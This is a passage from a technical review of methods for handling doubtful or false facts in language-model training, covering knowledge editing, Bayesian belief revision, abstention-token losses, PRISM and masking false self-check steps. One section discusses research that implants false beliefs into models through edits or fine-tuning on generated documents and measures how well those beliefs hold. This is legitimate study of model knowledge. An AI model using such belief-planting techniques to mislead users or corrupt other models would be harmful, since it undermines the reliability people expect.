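The AlphaEdit model scored at chance on MMLU, so its last figure reflects a general loss of ability. The LoRA and MEMIT models kept nearly all of their general ability but became much worse at judging passages. In a test where every search returned one correct, one outdated and one misleading document, accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% with LoRA and 45.4% with MEMIT. Three of the five combinations of model and method that Anand tested fell to chance on MMLU, while reliability stayed at 100%.

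Most of these edits came from CounterFact, a set of deliberately false changes to real facts, so some of the harm may come from their false content rather than the editing itself. On a second model, the size of the effect also varied threefold depending only on the order of the edits. Even so, a trainer who edits out many doubtful facts risks weakening the model's ability to judge later ones.

### Whether the model uses an edited fact

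A model can give the new answer and still reason from the old one. The researchers behind *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* edited Qwen3-32B with AlphaEdit and asked two kinds of question. One asked for the edited fact itself. The other needed it as a step, as "Who is the wife of the UK Prime Minister?" needs the prime minister's name. The model answered either at once or after writing out its reasoning:

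| Edits | Question | Answer at once | Answer after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic changes, such as a new chief executive | The fact itself | 96.5% | 17.5% |
| | A question that depends on it | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| Counterfactual changes | The fact itself | 97.6% | 35.5% |
| | A question that depends on it | 17.6% | 14.2% |

Reasoning made the model lose most of the edits, even the realistic ones. In one counterfactual example, a model trained with the researchers' own method first recalled an edited marriage, then called it "fictional" in its reasoning and went back to the original fact. Training on background stories and on questions that needed the new fact raised the score after reasoning to 83% on dependent counterfactual questions.

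Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply a model holds an implanted belief. One of their false facts was that bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They asked the edited model to write software for an oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, and had a second model argue against the claim over several turns. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a claim without the rest. Fine-tuning on 40,000 generated documents about a world where the claim was true usually produced beliefs that survived these tests, except when the claim contradicted basic knowledge, such as the law of gravity.

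Edits to what a model says also rarely carry over into the images it generates. For example, a model edited to say that apples are blue will usually still draw red ones. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in models that produce both text and images. The best combination of model and editing method showed the edited fact in only 18.5% of images, although text edits succeeded up to about 92% of the time.

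A shallow edit affects fewer of the model's other answers, but it doesn't make the model treat a doubtful fact as uncertain. The model asserts the new claim confidently when asked directly and relies on the old one elsewhere, when it should be less confident in both cases.

### Edited models against a Bayesian standard

Deciding what a model should believe after an edit is a case of what philosophers call belief revision. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve problems with how researchers have set up this task, and introduces a test in which the right degree of belief has an exact value.

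They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about an invented world, using names and relations from Wikidata, and trained a small language model on them from scratch. The sentences were noisy, so the same person might have attended one school in most sentences and another in a few. Some facts made others more likely, as a person's school affects their probable occupation. Alongside the language model, Hase and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences. It starts with one imaginary observation of every possible object and adds the real counts. A new fact $o^*$ enters as $n$ further observations:

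$$p(o^* \mid s, r) = \frac{1 + c_{o^*} + n}{m + N + n}$$

Here $c_{o^*}$ is the number of earlier sentences that gave $o^*$, $N$ is the number of earlier sentences about this subject and relation, and $m$ is the number of possible objects. The belief then spreads to a consequence $o_d$, such as an occupation, by averaging over the possible causes $o_u$, such as schools:

$$p(o_d \mid s) = \sum_{o_u} p(o_d \mid o_u)\,p(o_u \mid s)$$

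Hase and colleagues edited the language model with rank-1 LoRA, which earlier studies had found competitive with ROME. The results below are for edits that should have changed the most likely answer to a related question:

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edited fact: right answer | 90% | 100% |
| Edited fact: average error in probability | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Consequence: right answer | 97% | 1% |
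| Consequence: average error in probability | 0.34 | 0.59 |

The fall from 97% to 1% means that the model almost never reached the new right answer after an edit, not that the edit destroyed knowledge. When an edit gave the writer Grace Stone Coates a different university, the model learned the university but didn't update her probable occupation. It didn't even come to accept the sentence stating that the new fact "is true". The model had only 83 million parameters and handled "and", "or" and "not" poorly from the start, so a larger one might do better. But the later results on reasoning suggest that the problem doesn't disappear with size.

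#### What partial belief would require

The weight $n$ is the part that matters most for doubtful facts, because it represents the strength of the evidence. Suppose there are ten possible places for Benedict, and 30 earlier sentences all put it somewhere other than Portugal. The probability of Portugal is then $(1+n)/(40+n)$. Suppose also that people in a place speak Portuguese with probability 0.95 if it is in Portugal and 0.01 if it isn't. (All these numbers are invented.)

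| Weight of the new claim | Benedict is in Portugal | People there speak Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 5.6% |
| 38 | 50% | 48% |
| 740 | 95% | 90% |

A single sentence from a careless annotator should therefore barely change the model, and a claim that deserves even odds should shift the probabilities of its consequences about halfway. An ordinary edit aims for something like the last row, however weak the evidence. Hase and colleagues' test cases also used strong evidence, with $n$ set to 1,000 or to the smallest weight that gave at least 95%. They didn't test partial belief, though their method could score it just as exactly.

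### Editors that set a degree of confidence

Hase and colleagues point out that a model can express 80% confidence in two ways, so a trainer who wants that level of confidence first has to choose between them. The model can give the answer "Hubbard County" a probability of 0.8, or it can say "Hubbard County, I am 80% sure" with a probability near 1. Editing the answer's probability may leave the model's stated confidence unchanged, while editing the stated confidence makes the model look certain to anyone who reads its token probabilities. Nobody knows which better reflects what a chat model has learned.

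The simplest way to aim for the first is to scale the edit, as a gate can scale any finished update. At half strength, the layer's output for Benedict moves halfway to $v^*$, but the probability of the answer doesn't change in proportion. It could stay near zero or jump almost to one, so the trainer would have to search for the right strength for each fact. Even in theory, partial confidence has no single meaning. *Learning with Confidence* (2025) compares two belief-updating rules that give the same result at full confidence but different results at every level of partial confidence.

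One recent editor does take probabilities as its input. Qiu, Hakso and colleagues (2026), in *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing*, present SoftEdit, which receives a question, several possible answers and a target probability $p_k$ for each. The main part of its loss is

$$KL(\mathbf{p}\,\|\,\hat{\mathbf{p}}) + \frac{\ell_1 + \dots + \ell_K}{K}$$

where $K$ is the number of answers, $\hat{\mathbf{p}}$ contains the model's probabilities for the first token of each one, and $\ell_k$ is the ordinary SFT loss on the remaining tokens of answer $k$. The first term sets how often the model begins each answer, and the second makes sure that it finishes the one it began. Two further terms help the probabilities carry over to rephrased questions without spreading to similar questions that deserve different ones. SoftEdit isn't a locate-and-edit method. It stores a small weight change for each edit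 and applies it only when a new question is close enough to the original, much as Su and colleagues' stored gradients apply only to relevant questions.

Qiu and colleagues compared it with older editors that they had adapted to use the same probabilities. A score of 1 means that the model's distribution matches the target exactly:

| Method, on Llama 3.1 8B | Edited question | Rephrased question | Similar question with a different target |
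|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| GRACE, which stores a replacement activation | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| SoftEdit | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.47 |

This shows that an editor can set a chosen probability quite accurately. A trainer with conflicting documents about Benedict could use one to put 0.8 on Hubbard County and 0.2 on Portugal. In these experiments, though, the targets were the shares of people who gave each answer to a commonsense question. If most annotators wrongly believed that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, the same procedure would give that answer a high probability. The tests also don't cover what follows from an edited fact, so a model with the right probabilities for Benedict's location might still give one answer almost all the probability when asked what language people speak there.

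Later edits may also change a probability that an editor set correctly, even when the evidence for the fact hasn't changed. *CaseEdit* (2025) tracks a model's confidence in edited answers as edits accumulate, and treats growing uncertainty as a sign of interference from unrelated edits.

### Choosing the answer comes first

An edit request is typically a question and answer with no source. Hase and colleagues argue that this leaves the task underdefined, because a model should accept some updates and resist others, and the usual tests don't distinguish the two. The tests also mostly change true answers to false ones. Earlier work they cite found this easier than correcting a model's existing mistake, which is the kind of edit the arthritis claim needs.

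Another problem with that correction is that "Knuckle-cracking does not cause arthritis" removes an object from a triple without supplying a new one. Hase and colleagues note that such denials leave many possible worlds open, with little basis for choosing which one the model should adopt. A trainer could instead edit the answer to a yes-or-no question, but the evidence on reasoning suggests that this is unlikely to change the model's advice about joints. If nobody can verify a claim, the trainer has no $o^*$ to enter.

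The tests used in knowledge editing are easier to reuse for fine-tuning than the editing methods. Suppose a trainer has masked the Portugal claim during SFT and wants to check whether the model learned it anyway. The trainer can treat "Where is Benedict?" as a locality question, meaning that the model's distribution over answers should be the same as before. The same applies to paraphrases and to questions such as "What language do people speak in Benedict?", because a fact can be present in the weights without appearing in a direct answer. Anand's results are a reason to also test general ability and how the model treats conflicting documents.

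Editing could also repair errors after training. If the trainer later finds evidence that Benedict is in Hubbard County, they can change that one answer without repeating the run. This is reasonable for a handful of facts, but a fine-tuning set may contain thousands of doubtful ones, and that many edits could do more damage than the errors.

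## Two loss functions for doubtful words: selective abstention learning and PRISM

A trainer could change the loss during SFT so that the model learns doubtful words with less confidence, instead of editing facts after training. Selective abstention learning and PRISM both do this by adding a term to the loss for some tokens. Selective abstention learning adds it for words that the model fails to predict, while PRISM adds it for words that the model already predicts and that are labeled as risky.

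### A token for declining to learn

Ordinary SFT asks the model to give every target token a probability of 1, whatever it knew beforehand. Huang and colleagues add a rejection token to the vocabulary, written $R$ here, and let it take part of that probability. The share that moves to $R$ is

$$\alpha_t = \tau\left(1 - \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\max_v\, p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

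The fraction compares the target's probability with that of the model's favourite token. If the target is the favourite, $\alpha_t$ is zero. If the target is far less probable than the favourite, $\alpha_t$ approaches the cap $\tau$, which Huang and colleagues set to 0.5. The loss for an answer becomes

$$L_{\text{rej}} = -\sum_t \Big[(1-\alpha_t)\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \alpha_t \log p_\theta(R \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

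So each target keeps a token weight $w_t = 1 - \alpha_t$ of between 0.5 and 1, and $R$ gets the rest. To stop the model from rejecting too much, a second term penalises any probability on $R$ at positions where the model's favourite is already correct:

$$L_{\text{pen}} = -\sum_t \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}_t]\,\log\big(1 - p_\theta(R \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

The total loss is the sum of the two.

This design closely follows *I Don't Know* (Cohen, Dobler and colleagues, 2024), which used the same share, cap and penalty to continue a model's pretraining. Without the cap and the penalty, training collapsed and the model put most of its probability on the new token everywhere. With both, 72.5% of the answers that Mistral 7B gave on TriviaQA were correct, up from 52.0%, and it still answered 52.0% of all the questions correctly. On PopQA, which covers more obscure subjects, the share of given answers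 that were correct rose from 35.5% to 78.1%, but the share of all questions answered correctly fell from 35.5% to 20.5%. The method failed on the two smallest models, which had 70 and 160 million parameters.

Capping $\alpha_t$ at one half also means the target always keeps at least as large a share as $R$, so each pass over "Benedict is in Portugal" still teaches the model to say "Portugal". Once "Portugal" becomes the model's top prediction, $\alpha_t$ falls to zero, and the model gets ordinary SFT plus the penalty against rejecting. By this reasoning, the method slows the learning of an unfamiliar fact but doesn't block it, so the number of passes matters, and Huang and colleagues used three.

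The formula also doesn't distinguish facts from style. If a model gives a high probability to "The" as the first word of an answer, but the training answer begins with "Reports", training will move some probability to $R$ even though the difference is only stylistic. Cohen and colleagues suggest applying their loss only to tokens such as named entities, which would avoid much of this problem.

### Using the rejection token to choose an answer

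After training, the probability of $R$ serves as a running measure of the model's doubt. Huang and colleagues use it in beam search, a way of generating text in which the model extends several partial answers in parallel and keeps the best ones. The model may not write $R$ itself. It picks the answer

$$y^* = \arg\max_y\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \frac{\mu}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{1}{1 - p_\theta(R \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

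with $\mu = 1$. An answer that passes through points of high doubt can therefore lose to a slightly less probable one that doesn't.

This works only if $R$ is more probable where the model lacks knowledge. Huang and colleagues checked this on 500 PopQA questions, half of them known to the model. $R$ had a probability below 0.1 on 75.2% of the known questions and was among the three most probable tokens on 77.8% of the unknown ones.

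A trainer can also let the model write $R$, then discard the unfinished answer and have the model say it isn't sure. Huang and colleagues compared this version with R-Tuning, which trains a model directly on refusals to questions it can't answer. Their model answered more of the known questions correctly and refused more of the unknown ones than the R-Tuning model did.

### How much harm it prevents

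For their main tests, Huang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to write 10,000 short questions and answers from Wikipedia summaries. About 40% of them were unknown to Llama 3 8B. They also built 2,000 long examples, using the summaries themselves as answers, and 40% of these were about subjects whose pages had fewer than 100 views a month. All the training facts came from Wikipedia, so the experiment tests the effect of unknown facts and provides little evidence about false ones.

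They trained Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Mistral Nemo 12B, and tested each on four sets of short questions and two sets of long answers. For biographies they used FActScore, the percentage of the separate claims in a text that Wikipedia supports. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Test | Before fine-tuning | SFT | Abstention training only | Training and decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, accuracy | 67.03 | 64.09 | 65.61 | 66.52 |
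| Natural Questions, accuracy | 37.31 | 35.68 | 36.93 | 39.50 |
| PopQA, accuracy | 33.17 | 32.30 | 36.34 | 38.95 |
| SimpleQA, accuracy | 9.22 | 8.71 | 9.36 | 9.48 |
| Biographies, FActScore | 33.05 | 24.95 | 27.40 | 29.75 |
| LongFact, F1 | 68.87 | 64.52 | 65.43 | 67.21 |

SFT lowered the model's FActScore by 8.10 points, and the full method recovered 4.80 of them, or about three fifths. With the full method, the model did better than before fine-tuning on three of the four sets of short questions.

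The average number of correct claims per biography also fell, from 29.3 before fine-tuning to 13.9 after SFT and 17.7 with the method. Some of that drop probably comes from shorter biographies, since the long training answers were only about 200 words each.

#### Training or decoding?

In the biography test, the gain divides as follows:

| Model | FActScore lost in SFT | Recovered by training | Further gain with decoding |
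|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8.10 | 2.45 | 2.35 |
| Mistral 7B | 11.72 | 1.97 | 1.58 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 4.22 | 0.13 | 1.03 |

For the largest model, the new training loss made almost no difference in this test, though it raised the LongFact score by 2.8 points. The last column is also hard to interpret, because the SFT and training-only models used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, while the full method used beam search with six or eight partial answers. Huang and colleagues did not run beam search without the rejection penalty, so some of the decoding gain may come from the wider search. Going from four partial answers to eight changed average accuracy on the short questions by less than 0.4 points, but that doesn't show how much accuracy changes between greedy decoding and four partial answers.

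A fairer test of the training loss compares it with a simpler remedy under the same decoding. One baseline fine-tuned each model only on facts it had already learned. Its FActScores for the three models were 28.24, 19.37 and 28.19, compared with 27.40, 20.10 and 28.21 for abstention training alone. Average accuracy on the short questions was also within about 0.3 points for every model. The new loss therefore does roughly as well as removing the other facts from the training data, and it is still useful because the trainer doesn't have to find those facts first.

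Other ablations support the details of the design. Removing the penalty on needless rejection lowered average accuracy on the short questions by 0.4 to 1.3 points. For Llama 3 8B, raising the cap from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered average accuracy from 38.6% to 34.6%. When Huang and colleagues applied the same loss to general instruction data, the models' instruction-following scores changed by less than one point.

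### PRISM: lowering confidence in risky words

Xu and colleagues start from labels instead of the model's mistakes. To prepare the data, they split each training answer into atomic facts, the smallest separate claims it makes, and mark the words that express each one as a fact span. They also give each sentence $j$ a risk score $r_j$ between 0 (well supported) and 1 (unsupported), and record which earlier sentences it depends on.

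A sentence inherits the risk of the sentences that directly support it:

$$\tilde r_j = \max\Big(r_j,\ \max_{j' \to j} r_{j'}\Big)$$

Suppose the arthritis sentence has a risk of 0.6, and the next sentence, which says the arthritis weakens your grip, has a risk of only 0.1. The second sentence relies on the first, so its risk rises to 0.6. Masking only the arthritis sentence would miss this dependent claim. However, the formula uses the supporting sentence's original score, so risk passes only one step. A third sentence that depended only on the second would inherit 0.1. PRISM's added loss may also miss advice such as "so you should try to stop", because it applies only inside fact spans and advice isn't clearly a factual claim.

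#### Two gates and an added loss

Let $r_t$ be the risk of the sentence that contains token $t$, after this spreading. Let $p_t$ be the model's probability for the target token and $q_t$ its highest probability for any other token. PRISM penalises confidence in a token only if it passes two gates:

1. The target must be the model's favourite, so $p_t > q_t$.
2. The target must remain the favourite after a hypothetical cut. PRISM imagines reducing $p_t$ to $(1-r_t)p_t$ and sharing the difference among the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. The gate opens if

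$$(1-r_t)\,p_t \ \ge\ q_t\cdot\frac{1-(1-r_t)\,p_t}{1-p_t}$$

Xu and colleagues include the second gate because a large enough cut would make some other word the most likely. The model would then learn a different claim, which nobody had chosen as a target.

Write $m_t$ for a mask that is 1 inside fact spans and 0 elsewhere, and $g_t$ for the product of the two gates, each 1 when open and 0 when closed. The added loss is

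$$L_{\text{comp}} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{fact}}}\sum_t m_t\, g_t\, r_t\,\big[-\log(1-p_t)\big]$$

where $N_{\text{fact}}$ is the number of tokens in fact spans. The bracket grows without limit as $p_t$ approaches 1, so reducing this loss makes the model less sure of the token. The full objective is

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda L_{\text{comp}}$$

The first term is the ordinary SFT loss, and it still covers every token of the answer, including the risky ones. PRISM's mask only decides where the penalty may apply. On a risky token, the SFT loss pushes the target's score up in proportion to $1-p_t$, and the penalty pushes it down in proportion to $\lambda r_t p_t$. If $N_{\text{SFT}}$ is the number of tokens in the SFT loss, the two pushes on a single token with open gates balance when

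$$p_t = \frac{1}{1 + \lambda\, r_t\, N_{\text{SFT}}/N_{\text{fact}}}$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the best setting in the tests, and a third of all tokens in fact spans, this balance is at least 77%. The model therefore still learns to make the risky claim, but slightly less confidently.

Strangely, the second gate exempts the riskiest claims from the penalty. When $r_t = 1$, the left side of its condition is zero, so the gate stays shut and the token gets ordinary SFT. The gate is also harder to open the closer the risk is to 1, so PRISM acts mainly on claims of intermediate risk. That is reasonable for a claim nobody can verify, but a trainer who knows that a claim is false should delete or mask it before using PRISM.

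### What PRISM's tests measure

Xu and colleagues took their training data from a cleaned collection of real chatbot conversations, with the replies rewritten by DeepSeek-V3. They kept 265,568 examples and extracted about 3.3 million atomic facts from them, roughly 12 per reply. They fine-tuned three base models for one epoch.

Their factual score averages three tests. HHEM is a classifier that judges whether a text is supported by a reference document. The other two are PopQA and TriviaQA, but with five retrieved passages in the prompt for each question. The general score averages tests of broad knowledge (MMLU), mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval) and following instructions (IFEval). The baselines were SFT, selective abstention learning and NOVA, which filters out unfamiliar training examples:

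| Model | Score | SFT | Selective abstention | NOVA | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Factual | 74.01 | 72.96 | 74.35 | 74.49 |
| | General | 75.35 | 76.09 | 74.11 | 77.06 |
| Qwen3 8B | Factual | 72.98 | 75.04 | 74.89 | 75.73 |
| | General | 73.86 | 77.19 | 77.78 | 77.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Factual | 71.47 | 71.42 | 67.15 | 72.91 |
| | General | 47.31 | 46.99 | 49.14 | 47.97 |

PRISM has the highest factual score on all three models, beating SFT by 0.5 to 2.8 points and selective abstention learning by 0.7 to 1.5. But all three factual tests include the passages in the prompt, so a model can often answer a question without having learned the fact. The scores therefore can't show which doubtful facts ended up in the model's weights.

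The comparison with selective abstention learning is also uneven. Xu and colleagues kept its rejection penalty during decoding but left out beam search. The penalty at each step depends only on the words already written, so it is the same for every candidate next word and can't change which one ranks first. It matters only when the model compares several partial answers, as beam search does. In effect, Xu and colleagues tested the training loss without the decoding method that accounted for about half of Huang and colleagues' gain in biographies for Llama 3 8B.

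#### The cost of a stronger penalty

Xu and colleagues varied $\lambda$ on the smallest model:

| $\lambda$ | Factual average | General average | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (SFT) | 74.01 | 75.35 | 76.19 | 60.81 |
| 0.01 | 73.65 | 74.23 | 75.11 | 53.42 |
| 0.1 | 74.49 | 77.06 | 76.93 | 63.40 |
| 0.5 | 73.81 | 73.33 | 74.86 | 51.76 |
| 1.0 | 74.10 | 73.85 | 73.12 | 54.53 |

At the two strongest settings, the general average is 1.5 to 2 points below SFT. Xu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between factual correction and general ability, but the factual score at those settings is about the same as with no penalty.

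Variation between runs also looks large compared with the effects. A penalty of 0.01 hardly changes the loss, yet IFEval fell by 7.4 points and then rose by 10 when the penalty increased to 0.1. I would expect a smoother curve if the penalty were the cause. The same caution applies to Qwen3 8B in the main results. Its general score rose by almost 4 points with PRISM, but the whole gain came from IFEval, where the SFT run had scored unusually badly. On the other three tests, PRISM's average was slightly lower than SFT's.

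In another run, Xu and colleagues removed the mask, so that the penalty could act outside fact spans. The factual average barely changed, from 74.49 to 74.33, while the general average fell from 77.06 to 72.97. About two thirds of that fall again came from IFEval. Lowering confidence in ordinary words plausibly does more harm than good, but this run is weak evidence for that.

#### The missing test of a plain mask

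For a trainer considering masking doubtful facts, the most useful comparison would be with a plain loss mask made from the same labels. Xu and colleagues describe this baseline, which gives zero weight to every fact span with a factuality score below 1 and trains normally on everything else, but their main results don't include it.

One of PRISM's ablations may be the plain mask. It "keeps factual masking" but drops the part of PRISM that depends on the model's predictions, and it scored 73.84 on the factual tests and 74.99 on the general ones, both slightly below SFT. If this was the plain mask, masking brought no benefit here, but the description could also mean a penalty on all fact spans without the gates. Either way, the factual score is only 0.17 points below SFT's, on tests that don't measure recall.

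Other groups need to repeat the results in this area. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained models with five other methods for improving factuality, including one of Huang and colleagues' baselines. They did not fully reproduce the results of any of the five. On a shared set of tests, the only significant improvements over the starting model were one small gain and one that came from giving extremely short answers.

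### Which doubtful facts each method reaches

The two methods cover nearly opposite cases. The table assumes that PRISM has accurate labels, with false claims marked as risky but not at the maximum:

| Statement | Selective abstention learning | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Ernest Holmes founded Science of Mind (true, known) | Ordinary SFT, with a penalty on rejecting | Ordinary SFT |
| Benedict is in Hubbard County (true, unknown) | Part of the target moves to the rejection token | Ordinary SFT |
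| Knuckle-cracking can give you arthritis (false, already believed) | Ordinary SFT, with a penalty on rejecting | SFT, with a penalty on confidence |
| Benedict is in Portugal (false, unknown) | Part of the target moves to the rejection token | Ordinary SFT until "Portugal" becomes the favourite, then a penalty on confidence |

Selective abstention learning treats Hubbard County and Portugal alike, because the model predicts neither. On the arthritis claim, it is slightly worse than doing nothing. The model's prediction, "arthritis", matches the training text, so the extra term trains it not to treat the word as doubtful.

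PRISM can weaken the arthritis claim, and it can hold back "Portugal" without affecting "Hubbard County". But it does nothing while the model is first learning "Portugal", because the first gate opens only when that word is already the model's top prediction. PRISM therefore limits the model's confidence in a claim but doesn't stop the model from learning it. Neither paper tests the two losses together, though they could complement each other, with selective abstention learning slowing the learning of unexpected words and PRISM limiting confidence once the model had learned them.

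*Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) tests how far a model's own doubt can replace labels, which take money and effort to produce. The researchers trained two versions of each of six models to say "I'm not sure". For one version, they chose the training questions for this reply by checking the model's answers against a key. For the other, they chose questions where the model had given its own answer a low average log-probability. When both versions answered about the same share of new questions, the researchers found no detectable difference between them. For Llama 3.1 8B, 14.9% of the answers given were wrong with the key and 16.4% without it, down from 44.5% for the original model.

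That favours using the model's own doubt, which is easier to obtain than an answer key, but 36% of all items were confident wrong answers that this doubt couldn't flag. The answer key may have helped so little because a model trained with it still has to rely on some internal sense of doubt on new questions. PRISM's labels instead apply to particular claims in the training text, so they can mark a false claim even if the model is sure of it.

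### Who supplies the risk labels, and how accurate they are

All of this depends on PRISM's risk scores, but Xu and colleagues don't say who or what assigned them or how accurate they are. They call the training examples "verified", but the verification step only discards examples that their software couldn't parse.

The scores may not even measure truth. They may partly reflect whether the conversation supports a claim. Xu and colleagues record whether each fact relies on earlier parts of the reply or on the user's message, and they say the method needs no outside retrieval during training. A question about cracking your knuckles supports neither the gas sentence nor the arthritis one, so a score based on that support wouldn't help to separate them.

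People could not realistically label this much data. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, paid about $7.50 per claim to have people check language models' answers. At that price, PRISM's 3.3 million facts would cost about $25 million to check.

A language model with web search is the obvious substitute. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, used Claude 4 Sonnet this way to label names, dates and citations in long answers. It agreed with a human checker on 84% of a sample of 50. When the researchers planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, it found 80.6% of them but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details.

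Those error rates matter more when most of the text is true. If 5% of the details in a training set are wrong, a labeller with these rates would flag about 40 false details and 150 true ones in every thousand, so almost four fifths of the details it flagged as risky would be true. If 20% were wrong, 44% of the flagged details would still be true.

Amatya and colleagues found a similar imbalance in VeriScore, a program that checks claims against search results. On claims where two human annotators agreed, it was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. One reason is that it gives the same label to false claims and to true claims for which the search found no evidence. An obscure fact like Benedict's county is more likely to lack such evidence, so PRISM could penalise some of the unknown but true facts that a trainer wants the model to learn.

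PRISM's graded scores could help here, because a labeller could give an unsupported claim a medium risk and a contradicted one a high risk. The distinction would probably matter often, since Niwa and colleagues' annotators could neither support nor refute 29% of 1,913 claims, compared with 13% they found false.

The questions in that dataset came from misleading information that circulated on Japanese social media, so they resemble the arthritis claim more than most test questions do. All six language models that Niwa and colleagues tested were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supporting details. A labeller might therefore judge the sentence about gas in the knuckle-cracking answer correctly but misjudge the one about arthritis.

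The labels also have to mark the right words. Obeso and colleagues note that a marked span is often longer than the error in it. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last digits are wrong, but PRISM would penalise confidence in every word of the span that passed its gates. This does fairly little harm, because the SFT loss still trains the model to produce those words. A loss mask would remove that training altogether, so it needs more accurate labels than PRISM does.

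## Masking false steps and down-weighting unfamiliar examples

In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) wanted to teach a model to check its own answers. The training examples had to include the model's mistakes, so they used a loss mask meant to let the model learn the checking without learning the mistakes. They had accurate labels for the mask because they took their training questions from TriviaQA, which supplies the correct answers.

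### Masking false answers in a self-check

Their method, VeriFY, builds a written self-check for each training question:

1. The model answers the question.
2. A larger model writes a checking question, such as a rewording of the original.
3. The model answers the checking question without seeing its first answer.
4. The model answers the original question again, now with the checking question and its answer in the prompt.
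5. A judge model decides whether the first and revised answers agree. If they do, the example ends with the answer. If they don't, it ends with a statement that the model doesn't know.

In one example, the question is who was US president when the first Peanuts cartoon appeared. The model first answered Eisenhower, then correctly answered Truman twice. Because the first and revised answers disagree, the example ends with "I do not have sufficient knowledge to answer this question." The model learns to decline in such cases, even when its revised answer is right.

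Altinisik and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on self-checks like this one, using three versions of the loss. Call the stages $s_1, \dots, s_K$, and let $H_j = 1$ if stage $j$ contains a false answer. With no masking, the model trains on every stage. Minimal masking leaves out only the false ones:

$$L_{\text{MM}} = -\sum_{j:\,H_j=0}\ \sum_{t \in s_j} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Span masking finds the last false stage, $k^*$, and leaves out everything up to and including it:

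$$L_{\text{SM}} = -\sum_{j>k^*}\ \sum_{t \in s_j} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In the Peanuts example, both masks remove only the first answer. If the model had also answered the checking question wrong, minimal masking would remove both wrong answers but still train on the question between them, while span masking would remove all three.

The table averages the published TriviaQA results over the eight models. Knowledge probing, a simpler baseline, trains a model to decline questions it previously got wrong.

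| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 29.7% | 3.4% |
| Knowledge probing | 53.2% | 8.6% | 38.2% |
| Self-checks, no masking | 59.4% | 10.2% | 30.4% |
| Self-checks, minimal masking | 62.7% | 12.0% | 25.3% |
| Self-checks, span masking | 63.0% | 12.4% | 24.6% |

Most of the fall in wrong answers came from the self-checks rather than the masks. Both masks raised the number of right answers in all eight models, but they also raised the number of wrong ones in five. Altinisik and colleagues also tested two of the models on three other sets of questions. In five of the six comparisons, the models answered less accurately after minimal masking than without masking.

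The main effect of masking was that the models declined less often. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that training without a mask reinforces the false answers. A model might then give more wrong first answers, contradict itself more often and decline questions it could have answered. Consistent with this explanation, questions that the models answered correctly before training but declined afterwards made up 8.9% of all questions without masking, 6.8% with minimal masking and 6.4% with span masking. But the tests score only the final answer, after the self-check, so they don't show directly whether the masks kept false claims out of the weights.

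The training set also omits the hardest errors. Altinisik and colleagues discarded self-consistent errors, where the first answer was wrong and the revised answer agreed with it. The arthritis claim is an error of this kind. A model that always links knuckle-cracking with arthritis would presumably pass its own check and give that answer.

Self-checks from one model don't work well for another. Gemma 2 9B declined only 1.5% of questions after training on self-checks from a Qwen model, compared with about 15% after training on its own self-checks. Trainers who want a model to decline questions it can't answer should therefore build the training examples from that model's answers or those of a closely related model.

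### What the model still learns from masked text

A masked answer stays in the context, so the model uses it when predicting everything that follows. VeriFY depends on this, because the model can't learn to reject "Eisenhower" unless the word is in the context. The masked words also affect the update. The model attends to its internal vectors for "Eisenhower" when predicting the verdict, so the gradient from the verdict changes how it computes those vectors.

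The experiments don't show whether leaving false answers in the context does any harm, because both masks leave them there and no version deletes them or hides them from the model's attention. VeriFY is also a favourable case, because the text after a false answer usually questions it. In an ordinary document, the text after a masked claim often builds on it, as advice to stop cracking your knuckles builds on the claim that it causes arthritis.

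Other research shows that masking a token doesn't hold the model's prediction at that position still. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking*, found that the model still became more certain at masked positions during training and moved further from its original predictions. This is what one would expect when all tokens share the same weights. They respond by adding two terms for the masked tokens:

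$$L = L_{\text{mask}} + \lambda_{KL}\,\overline{KL} - \lambda_H\,\overline{H}$$

Here $L_{\text{mask}}$ is the SFT loss on the unmasked tokens. $\overline{KL}$ is the average KL divergence between the model's current and original predictions at the masked positions, and $\overline{H}$ is the average entropy there, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. The KL term keeps the predictions near their original values, and the entropy term discourages certainty.

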